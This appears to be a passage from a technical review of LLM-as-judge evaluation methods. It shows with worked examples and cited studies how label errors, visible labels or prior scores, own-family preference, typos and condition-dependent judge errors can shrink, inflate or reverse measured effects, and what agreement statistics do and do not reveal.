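| Borderline prompts count as | Emotional | Factual | Average of the two types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Factual | 3.00 | 1.33 | 2.17 |

Relabelling the borderline prompts as factual raises both effects, although no reply has changed. The plain average over all 100 prompts stays at 2. But many benchmarks weight each type equally, and by that method the overall effect rises from 1.83 to 2.17. Labels also affect the plain average when evaluators use them to choose which prompts to include.

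In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how system prompts affect 13 models' refusals of safe and unsafe requests. Ten models received 850 requests, but three expensive ones received only 28 to 30. To check how much their results depended on the choice of requests, they repeated the analysis on matching subsets. The estimates of how well models told safe from unsafe requests changed in size, but the main effects of system prompts on the models' willingness to refuse kept their direction.

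### One model as labeller and judge

Wrong labels can widen a gap when the same model labels the prompts and rates the replies, because one misreading can affect both the label and the rating. Suppose replies to 100 emotional prompts average 4 for flattery and replies to 100 factual prompts average 3, but the labeller mistakes 20 chatty factual prompts for emotional ones. If a separate judge rates every reply correctly, the "emotional" group averages 3.83 and the "factual" group 3, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.83. If the labeller is also the judge, and the chatty tone leads it to score the replies to those 20 prompts two points too high, the "emotional" average rises to 4.17 and the gap grows to 1.17. If there were no true gap, the same errors would create one of 0.33.

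That example concerns scores under one condition. The same errors would distort the estimate of the warm prompt's effect only if the judge overrated the warm and control replies by different amounts.

A model's rating errors can average zero and still distort the measured gap between two groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a case where a model rates one group too high and another too low by the same amount. If each error is half a point, the measured gap is off by a full point. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that each model has its own pattern of errors, so replacing the model can change the bias. Random errors in a label usually weaken an effect, but according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), errors related to the variables under study can bias it in any direction and even reverse it.

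In epidemiology, two classifications have dependent errors if a mistake in one changes the chance of a mistake in the other. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists such errors among the exceptions to the rule that misclassification shrinks effects. Its example is a questionnaire that asks the same people about both their exposure and their health. Automatic classifiers can also make dependent errors. *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* describes how a program that misidentifies speakers in recordings of children can create false correlations between the amounts of speech it assigns to different speakers.

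None of these studies measures the problem for a model that labels prompts and then rates the replies. The nearest check is in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026), which gave 16 models short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," and recorded what the models wrote about. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the texts and labeled the topics of all of them. To see whether this double role had affected the results, Kwon and Zou had a Gemini model and Claude Opus 4.5 relabel 32,768 of the texts.

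Any two of the three labellers agreed on the topic of 72% to 75% of the texts, and all three agreed on 63%. Many disagreements were between neighbouring topics, such as medicine and biology. Each topic's exact share varied slightly between labellers, but the order of the main topics stayed the same. Under all three labellers, maths and programming made up more than half of the GPT-OSS models' texts, and the Llama models wrote the least about those subjects.

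When Kwon and Zou used AI models to label the difficulty of maths and programming texts, the size of the gap between model families depended on which model did the labelling. Claude classed 68% of the GPT-OSS models' programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 28% of the Llama models'. Gemini also rated the GPT-OSS models' texts the most difficult, but its labels showed smaller differences between families. Kwon and Zou labelled replies, not prompts, and had no reliable human labels to show which labeller was more accurate.

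*Work-life conflict and associations with work- and nonwork-related factors* notes that taking two survey measurements from separate sources reduces the risk of shared errors. Evaluators can do this by having one model label the prompts and another rate the replies. This only partly reduces the risk, because different models often make the same mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch found with judges.

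### Labels and earlier scores that the judge can see

Even a correct label can distort a rating if the judge sees it. If a judge is told that a reply came from the warm prompt, or that the question was emotional, the label may bias it toward finding more flattery. Several experiments have tested this kind of influence by keeping the text the same and changing only its supposed author or an earlier verdict. They did not vary the stated prompt type.

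In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate one another's selections from 1 to 7. Because the models wrote no text, judges could not use writing style to tell which model had made a selection. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but the difference ranged from 0.19 points for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.65 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

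The direction was less consistent when the same ten models rated research proposals. An "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 1-to-10 scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

A file name can change a judge's score. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), three recent models rated four of Popov's own texts from 0 to 10 under different file names. Compared with a neutral name or one containing "Sergey", names that credited a chatbot lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.20, but raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.12. In a second experiment with 90 texts written by language models, all three judges gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under chatbot names than under human names. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second experiment left out the neutral file name.

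Small averages hid larger effects on individual texts. Gemini scored files from "Chen" only 0.05 points lower than files from "Sergey" on average, but that average included a bonus of 0.24 on an exam answer and a penalty of 0.35 on a book excerpt. For Claude, only 18% of the variance due to file names in the second experiment was consistent across texts. A correction based on a judge's average response to a label would therefore miss most of the effect.

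Naming a rival model can have a much larger effect. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's texts scored 60% overall under their true label and 18% when labeled as Gemini's. By contrast, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found shifts of less than one percentage point when it attributed statements to "a person" or to a language model. Mistral agreed slightly less with statements attributed to a language model than with unattributed ones, and OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more.

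Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how earlier scores influence judges. Eight judges rated 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99. The table shows how this information changed the average score and the share of texts that reached 4, the mark for acceptance.

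| Judge | Change in score | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −6 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4 points |

The drop in scores was larger than chance would explain for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. Among the other seven judges, the largest drop was 28 times the smallest.

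Including a prior score in the prompt sometimes affected the judge's score more than the value of that prior score did. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 with no extra information to 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and to 4.36 when it also gave an attempt number and a prior score. Changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 barely changed the probabilities of the scores GPT-4.1 gave. The attempt number and prior score appeared together, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the prior score alone.

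A shift like this cancels if the judge is given the same kind of information in both conditions. But some systems have a model revise its answer and then show the judge the first draft's score. If Claude 4.5 Sonnet were shown a low score with the revision and no score with the draft, it would typically rate an unchanged answer about 0.7 points lower the second time.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested earlier category labels, which are closer to prompt types than scores are. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three categories of compliance with a company's rules. It was right 76% of the time without an earlier label and 68% when the prompt included a wrong one. On 222 other messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of the errors without seeing the old label and 11% when it saw the label. A second model that checks prompt labels should therefore not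 see the first model's answers.

Leaving irrelevant information out of the prompt is safer than telling the judge to ignore it, which had mixed results. With the 219 messages, a warning kept accuracy at 74% whether or not the prompt included a wrong label. On a summary-scoring task, scores dropped by 0.46 points with the same warning and 0.43 without it, and instructions to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63.

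### Judging the output alone

Gupta and Tanwisuth went further and showed their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, only the reply. Without the user's request or the system prompt, the judge could not favour the behaviour that the system prompt called for. It sorted replies into six categories, such as compliance, refusal and a request for clarification. It judged each reply three times with differently worded rubrics, and the three sets of verdicts agreed fairly well (an average kappa of 0.75).

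When the verdicts conflicted, a panel of judges decided. The panel saw the earlier verdicts, which could have influenced it in the way Kapetanovic and colleagues describe. One person who checked 105 replies agreed with the final labels on 72 (69%). Most disagreements involved "safe help", where a model offers limited assistance instead of refusing.

A judge can't assess some qualities from the reply alone. Gupta and Tanwisuth dropped or merged categories that required knowledge of the user's intent. They also warn that a reply may claim to follow the higher-priority of two conflicting instructions without doing so. In the flattery evaluation, the judge needs the user's short story to decide whether praise for it is deserved. The staff could still hide the system prompt, the prompt-type label, the model's name and any earlier scores from the judge.

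Hiding labels doesn't remove clues in the reply itself, such as the warm tone a warm reply usually has. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, where style held no such clues, judges without labels showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers accounted for quality and severity and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied. In Popov's 90 texts, style could provide clues. Under a neutral file name, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored texts from their own model families 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower.

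## When the direction holds and when it reverses

The two judges in the *CoMPASS* benchmark agreed almost perfectly on which chat models encourage emotional attachment most. They agreed much less about how each model responds to pressure from a user, and for some models they disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

To build the benchmark, Singh and colleagues had a language model play four invented users, including a student worried about an exam and a widowed retiree. Each user talked to eight chat models for up to 12 turns. In the control condition, the user stayed emotionally distant. In the other four conditions, the user gradually treated the chat model as a person, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. They ran every combination five times, which produced 800 conversations.

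Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 then rated every reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals, such as returning a user's affection. A 0 meant the reply maintained a boundary, a 1 meant it was neutral, a 2 meant it mildly reinforced the user's attachment, and a 3 meant it actively reinforced it.

With eight models, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that the two judges' rankings differed only by one swap of neighbouring models. Their ratios, 7.1 and 2.4, differed mainly because the GPT judge's scores were 0.66 points higher on average. Under the Claude judge, the averages ran from 0.139 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.987 for Grok 3 Fast. Going by the published differences between the judges, the GPT judge gave these two models roughly 0.7 and 1.7, so the raw gap between them was about as large under both judges.

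The effects of pressure held up less well. Singh and colleagues planned 24 comparisons in advance, one for each pairing of a model with a single type of pressure, to test whether the pressure raised the matching score above the control.

| | Claude judge | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Average score in control conversations | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Comparisons with a significant increase | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
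| Comparisons with a decrease | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

Ten verdicts changed from significant under the Claude judge to not significant under the GPT judge. In seven comparisons, the GPT judge found a decrease where the Claude judge had found an increase. Singh and colleagues count all seven among the ten changed verdicts, but their detailed results imply that only six were, because the seventh, Claude Haiku's dependency score, was not significant under either judge. The tests were only for increases, so they could not show that any of the decreases was larger than expected by chance.

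Five of the seven reversals involved the two Claude models, where the effects were small. Under the Claude judge, for example, pressure to treat the model as a person raised Claude Haiku's score by 0.083 points, compared with 1.36 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

### Whether a floor explains the reversals

Singh and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a floor in the GPT judge's scores. The GPT judge rarely gave a 0, so it scored control conversations near 1 when the Claude judge scored them near 0, which left less room for an increase. They suspect that the GPT judge applied one clause of the rubric too broadly. Under that clause, which covered only the dependency signals, judges were to score ordinary empathy towards a distressed user as 1 instead of 0.

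A floor that turns every 0 into a 1 explains why effects shrank, but it can't explain a reversal if pressure shifts replies upwards at every level of the scale, a condition called stochastic dominance. The floor then hides some of the increase, and what remains is zero or positive.

One possibility is that the distributions cross. In the invented example below, pressure turns many 0s into 1s but also removes some 2s. The floor hides the first change but not the second.

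| | Scored 0 | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Average | Average with every 0 raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Pressure | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.45 | 1.05 |

Another possibility is that the GPT judge raised its scores more for control replies than for replies under pressure. Under a literal reading of the rubric, a reply to a student who only wants help with an exam topic would score 1, for neutral, because there is no boundary to maintain. A reply that kindly declines a user's profession of love would score 0. If every control reply scored 1, and a fifth of the replies under pressure scored 0 while the rest scored 1, the measured effect would be −0.2, and a model that refused less often would appear to respond worse to pressure.

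This would fit the fact that the reversals are concentrated among the Claude models. Claude Haiku refused so firmly that 71 of its 80 conversations under pressure ended early. The explanation is still a guess, but Singh and colleagues have released the scores, so anyone could check whether the GPT judge gave its few 0s mostly to refusals. If it did, the two judges were measuring different things, because the Claude judge gave a 0 to any reply that did not encourage attachment, while the GPT judge gave one only to replies that actively resisted it.

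### Why the correlation was 0.80 overall and 0.47 within a model

Across all 800 conversations, the judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80. Within a single model's conversations, the correlation averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82.

The difference comes from how much the conversations vary. If two judges respond equally strongly to quality and have equal amounts of independent error, then

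correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + one judge's error variance)

If each judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15, the correlation between judges will be 0.88 for conversations whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. It will fall to 0.31 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, although the judges are no less accurate. In the benchmark, the Claude judge's scores had a standard deviation of 0.43 for Gemini 3 Flash, where the correlation between judges was 0.82, and 0.14 for Claude Haiku, where it was 0.28.

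Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from the large differences between models, which both judges detected. But each effect of pressure is a difference between conversations with the same model, so the lower, within-model correlations are the relevant ones. For four of the eight models, the correlation was below 0.6, the minimum acceptable level Singh and colleagues had set in advance.

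### How often automated labels get the sign wrong

When two judges disagree about direction, at least one is wrong, but without a reference nobody can tell which. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared automated labels with a reference on 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels.

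The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour manifestos. They tested each hypothesis once with the reference labels, which came mostly from people, and once with each set of automated labels. They sorted the mistakes into four kinds:

- A Type I error is a significant effect where the reference labels show none.
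- A Type II error is a missed effect.
- A Type S error is a significant effect with the wrong sign.
- A Type M error is a significant effect with the right sign but the wrong size.

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean any choice of model, prompt or settings that leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. The table shows the results for the true effects. Its fourth column is calculated from the second and third, and the last gives the average error in size when the sign was right.

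| Model | Missed | Wrong sign | Wrong sign, as a share of significant results | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 4% | 6% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 5% | 7% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 7% | 11% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 16% | 38% | 77% |

Across all 18 models, the wrong sign appeared in 4% to 16% of true effects, and the average error in size ranged from 41% to 77%. The low rates of wrong signs are less reassuring than they look. Random labels also gave the wrong sign in only 4% of cases, because they produced a significant result for just 7% of the true effects. Counting wrong signs as a share of significant results is a fairer test, and GPT-4o did far better than chance on it, with the right direction for about 94% of the true effects it found. But only 2.7% of the effects for which it had the right direction were within 10% of the correct size.

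False alarms were more common than wrong signs. When the reference labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. Automated labels may therefore show a significant effect in one direction when there is no clear effect.

The risk of a wrong conclusion depended heavily on the task. For some models, the overall rate was about 5% for detecting humour and over 65% for classifying political ideology. The risk was highest when the reference result was close to the threshold for significance, where the rate of false alarms approached 70%. On one task, even some labels that scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

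For 68% of the true effects, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction, so someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing among the combinations. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the reference labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the automated labels give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count a missed effect, even if the two estimates are nearly the same. Errors in sign and size are less sensitive to such small differences. Baumann and colleagues also treat the reference labels as correct. They removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which made the reference cleaner but probably made the tasks easier than real ones.

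### How much human labels helped

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using a small sample of human labels to prevent these errors. Adding human labels to the automated ones did little to reduce false alarms, which stayed at 30% to 38%. In a collection of 10,000 texts, 100 human labels replace only 1% of the automated ones.

Using only human labels worked better. With 100 human labels, the rate of false alarms was about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, compared with 31% to 50% for automated labels alone.

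Two statistical corrections, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, use the human sample to estimate the model's errors and remove them from the result. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference brought false alarms down to the intended 5%. But the corrected analyses missed many more true effects, with a miss rate up to 60 percentage points higher than when human and model labels were mixed without correction. The best method therefore depends on whether a false alarm or a missed effect would do more harm.

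Choosing the model that did best on the human-labelled sample lowered the overall risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o. With only a few human labels, adding labels from a strong model could also reduce the risk.

### Tests with newer models

The 18 models in that study date from 2024 and 2025. Current models are much more capable and should make fewer of these errors, although the gains in the study slowed as models got larger. The overall risk was 50% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 37% for the 8-billion model and 32% for the 70-billion model.

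A smaller test with some newer open-weight models also found that some effects kept their direction and others reversed. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang had eight models redo the human scoring in two published studies, then repeated the original analyses. The first study was a randomized trial of reading lessons with 5,494 young pupils in the United States. By the human scores, the lessons improved pupils' argumentative writing on social studies by 0.44 on a standardized scale. All eight models' scores also showed a significant improvement, but a smaller one, with estimates from 0.19 to 0.35.

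The second study examined economic news on Russian state television. Human coders had found that reports were about 24 percentage points more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good news than with bad news. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models reproduced this result, but the effect reversed with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

Gemma 3 27B had come closest to the human estimate in the first study. A judge's accuracy on one task is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Correlation with human scores was not a much better guide. GPT-OSS-120B's essay scores correlated more closely with the human scores than Gemma's did (0.73 against 0.65), but its estimate of the lessons' effect was further from the human estimate.

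### When a judge's errors depend on the condition

The simplest way for a judge with a positive slope to reverse an effect is differential error, which means error that depends on the condition. In the straight-line model, both conditions had the same offset, so subtraction removed it. If the judge has one offset for warm replies and another for control replies, the subtraction leaves their difference behind:

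observed difference = slope × true difference + (offset for warm replies − offset for control replies)

Suppose a judge mistakes a warm tone for sincerity, so it scores warm replies one point lower for flattery than control replies that flatter just as much. The gap between its offsets is −1. The table shows what this judge would report if its slope were 0.8.

| True effect of the warm prompt | Slope alone | Slope and gap | Result |
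|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.6 | Reversed |
| +3 | +2.4 | +1.4 | Less than half the true size |
| −3 | −2.4 | −3.4 | Inflated |

The gap reverses an effect when it has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude than the slope times the true difference, so small effects are the easiest to reverse. A large effect keeps its direction, but its measured size can be too small or too large, depending on the sign of the gap.

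In an ordinary experiment, most Type S errors come from small, noisy samples, and they become rarer as the sample grows. But a gap between offsets stays the same size however many replies the staff collect, so more data does not correct a reversal caused by the gap. With 10,000 replies, scores from the judge in the first row would still show a decrease of 0.6 points, with very little statistical uncertainty.

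For yes/no verdicts, the gap comes from differences in the judge's error rates. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives the formula:

observed difference = slope × true difference + change in sensitivity × p − change in specificity × (1 − p)

Here p is the true share of "yes" cases in the treated condition, each change is the treated value minus the control value, and the slope is for the control condition. In Schultzberg's example, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so its slope is 0.85. A new version of a product raises the share of good replies by two percentage points, to 65%. If the judge is three points less sensitive to good replies from the new version, the measured change is 0.85 × 2 − 3 × 0.65, or −0.25 points, a slight decline despite the real improvement.

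By the same formula, the part of the observed effect due to differential error is at most the larger of the two changes in error rates. If a team can show that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by no more than three percentage points between conditions, any observed effect larger than three points must have the right sign, as long as the judge does better than chance on the control replies.

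Overall accuracy gives little warning of this problem. Yang and Wang simulated three automated readers that search medical records for a drug's side effects, with a true effect of 1.0 in their statistical model:

| Reader | Overall accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Makes random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients and 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients and 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

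The least accurate reader gave a better estimate than the second. The other two readers were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look much more harmful.

### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge that favours models from its own family makes differential errors whenever it compares them with other models. This bias is easy to mismeasure, since the Qwen answers that a Qwen judge prefers may actually be better.

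Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, avoided this by holding the candidate fixed and changing the judge. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge compared its own answers.

A Yi judge favored answers from its own family, which were the weakest of the four. It gave them about 50% support, while judges from the other families gave them only 42%. The naive measure misses this bias because the Yi judge supported its own family's answers no more than it supported the other families' on average.

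All four families received more support from their own judges, with gaps ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The preference remained when the researchers accounted for human judgments of quality, although the two people who made those judgments agreed only moderately with each other.

A preference of this size can reverse a close comparison. If judges from other families gave a Llama model 53% of the wins against a Yi model, a Yi judge with a lift of 7.6 points would give the Llama model about 45%. The average lift of 6.7 points was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard based on win rates, though this comparison is rough because a judge's lift and a leaderboard gap are different quantities.

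Awuni and colleagues measured the preference using 72 combinations of prompts, judge sizes and rules for ties. It was positive every time but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points.

Familiarity may be part of the cause. Each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to the judges in their own family's answers as in other answers, and accounting for this reduced the statistical link between family and preference by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make an answer both predictable and appealing.

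Chae and colleagues found that labeling a selection as a judge's own can create a similar gap even when the text contains no clues.

### Typos that create bias

Differential error can also come from features of the text unrelated to the quality being rated. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,822 responses to questions that might invite a stereotype. For example, two named employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. Four judges decided whether each response pointed to one of the two people or stayed neutral, then judged the same responses again with typos in up to 30% of the words.

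| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | Net rise in responses judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 6.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 2.4 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 0.2 points |

Here "biased" means only that the response favoured one of the two people. The researchers did not check whether the choice matched a stereotype or whether the judges' first verdicts were right.

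Suppose someone used the Llama judge to compare edited articles with forum posts full of typos. If both were equally biased, the posts would appear about six points worse. If the posts were slightly less biased, the typos could reverse the result. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the distortion would be too small to matter in most studies, so a stronger judge largely solves this problem.

The weaker judges all erred toward calling noisy responses biased. Ryu and colleagues tested 100 combinations of judge, noise type and noise amount, and the noise never significantly reduced the number of responses judged biased. They suggest that a judge has to understand the whole response to call it neutral, but can choose a side based on a surviving fragment. Replacing the Llama judge with Qwen3 or Gemma would have changed the size of the false effect but confirmed its direction.

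### Opposite results from the same medical answers

Two judges can also reach opposite conclusions that are both statistically significant. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) generated questions that patients might ask a medical chatbot and rewrote them in different styles. Three judges then decided, among other things, whether each answer advised the patient to seek medical care.

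The researchers compared one chatbot's answers to questions written at an eighth-grade level with and without attention to detail. The chatbot recommended medical care more often when the question lacked detail according to the Olmo judge, but less often according to the Qwen judge. Both judges evaluated the same answers, and both differences were significant.

If both judges had applied the same definition with constant error rates, and both did better than random guessing, only chance could have produced this result. Chance may have played a part, because the comparison was one of many in the study. The other possible explanations are that at least one judge's errors depended on the style of the question, or that the judges defined advice to seek care differently. One might count any mention of a doctor, for example, while the other counts only a clear recommendation.

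Agreement among the three judges was poor, with an average kappa of 0.118. Olmo and Qwen agreed best, with a kappa of 0.48 on whether an answer suggested managing symptoms at home. Despite this moderate agreement on individual answers, the two judges reached opposite conclusions about the groups.

### When agreement on direction is weak evidence

Researchers often run a second judge to check that a result does not depend on the first. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes.

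Suppose each judge gets the direction of an effect wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two judges will be wrong in only 1.2% of the cases where they agree. Now suppose that half of each judge's mistakes have a shared cause that misleads both, as typos might. The two judges will then be wrong in 5.8% of the cases where they agree. Adding more judges with the same weakness does not help, since a unanimous panel of five would still be wrong about 6% of the time.

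Language models often make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that most judges repeated the confident errors of a quite different kind of classifier. A second judge is therefore most useful if it is likely to make different mistakes from the first.

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a deliberately severe second judge, on the reasoning that a conclusion does not depend on the choice of judge if its sign stays the same under a severe one. The study sensibly uses this judge to check only signs and rankings, not sizes. But severity that is equal in both conditions cancels out of the difference between them, so it cannot change the sign. A severe judge that shares the first judge's bias toward a warm tone would confirm the same wrong direction.

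How a study presents material to a judge can matter as much as which judge it uses. In the same study, one effect was +0.187 when the judge could see labels from the simulation, +0.150 when separate calls judged the two parties to the conversation, and +0.018 under a different procedure that rated whole sessions. All three estimates were positive, but the margin of error for +0.150 included zero.

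Agreement between judges is stronger evidence when their known biases favor opposite results. If a Llama model beats a Yi model under a Llama judge, family preference might be the reason, but it cannot explain the result if the Llama model also wins under a Yi judge. The same reasoning supports the order of models in *CoMPASS*, where a judge from OpenAI also placed Anthropic's models at or near the bottom for encouraging attachment. Such agreement does not rule out a bias that both judges share, such as a tendency to mistake ordinary friendliness for encouragement.

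## What agreement between raters shows about validity

Evaluators usually justify using a judge by reporting how well it agrees with people, with other judges or with itself. These statistics are sensitive to different errors, and most provide little information about the size of an effect.

Suppose a panel of people and two automated judges rate the same ten replies for flattery from 0 to 10. Judge J halves every difference between replies. Judge K scores every reply two points too low.

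| | Control replies | Warm replies | Averages | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 2, 2, 4, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 8, 10, 10 | 4 and 8 | 4 |
| Judge J | 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 | 5 and 7 | 2 |
| Judge K | 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 6, 8, 8 | 2 and 6 | 4 |

Judge K gets the effect exactly right, and Judge J reports half of it. Yet Judge J does at least as well as Judge K on every common statistic except the slope:

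| Agreement with the panel | Judge J | Judge K |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 40% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Pearson's and Spearman's correlations | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall's W | 1 | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Mean signed error | 0 | −2 |
| Slope of judge scores on panel scores | 0.5 | 1 |

### What each statistic can detect

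Exact agreement is the share of replies to which both raters give the same score. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned its usual mix of scores at random. For Judge J it is 20%, so kappa is (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25. In this basic form, kappa counts a one-point disagreement the same as a ten-point one. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can weight each disagreement by the squared difference between the scores, as in the table, and handle more than two raters.

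Severity and compression don't affect correlations or Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely several raters' rankings match. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between replies, with differences in severity counted as error. Both judges score lower on it, but how much lower depends on how much the replies vary. With replies as varied as these, a judge that halves the effect can still reach 0.82.

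Mean signed error is the average of the judge's scores minus the panel's. It finds Judge K's severity at once but misses Judge J's compression, because Judge J scores the control replies one point too high and the warm replies one point too low. Calculating it separately for each condition solves this problem:

judge's effect − panel's effect = signed error on warm replies − signed error on control replies

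For Judge J that is −1 − 1 = −2, exactly the missing part of the effect. The equation holds for any pattern of errors, so this is the most direct check on an effect.

The slope shows compression, but random error in the panel's scores also flattens it. If those scores have a reliability of 0.8, a judge with a true slope of 1 will show a slope of 0.8. If the judge's scores are on the horizontal axis instead, random error in those scores flattens the slope. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) plotted average human ratings of social bias against a judge's ratings and found that the human ratings rose with the judge's but covered a narrower range. People may have used less of the scale, but random error in the judge's ratings would also flatten the line.

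The ranking of judges can change when evaluators use a different statistic to measure performance. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that if two such measures do not always rise together, they will rank some judges in opposite orders.

Correlations also depend on which items are included, as the conversations in *CoMPASS* showed. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges rated whether two database entries described the same thing. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.92 across all pairs, but at only 0.23 to 0.41 among the pairs that truly matched. People scored all the matching pairs high, which left little variation to correlate with.

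### Correcting for chance

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed exactly with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this drop of 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points to chance agreement.

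Norman and colleagues are right that "85% agreement" overstates how well a judge agrees with people, but chance explains only part of the gap between that figure and kappa. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, fell from 0.849 on exact agreement to 0.511 on kappa. They put chance agreement on the benchmark's three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) at about one third, and correcting 0.849 for that gives 0.77. Most of the remaining drop probably comes from ties, because exact agreement leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and kappa includes them. On RewardBench, which has two labels and no ties, the same judge fell only from 0.956 to 0.898, close to the 0.91 that chance correction alone would give.

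Kappa can also mislead when the correct label never varies. RewardBench's standard files always list the better answer first, so unless the order is changed, the correct label is always "A". If a judge outputs "A" 95% of the time, observed and chance agreement are both 95%, and kappa is zero. Norman and colleagues randomized the order and got kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

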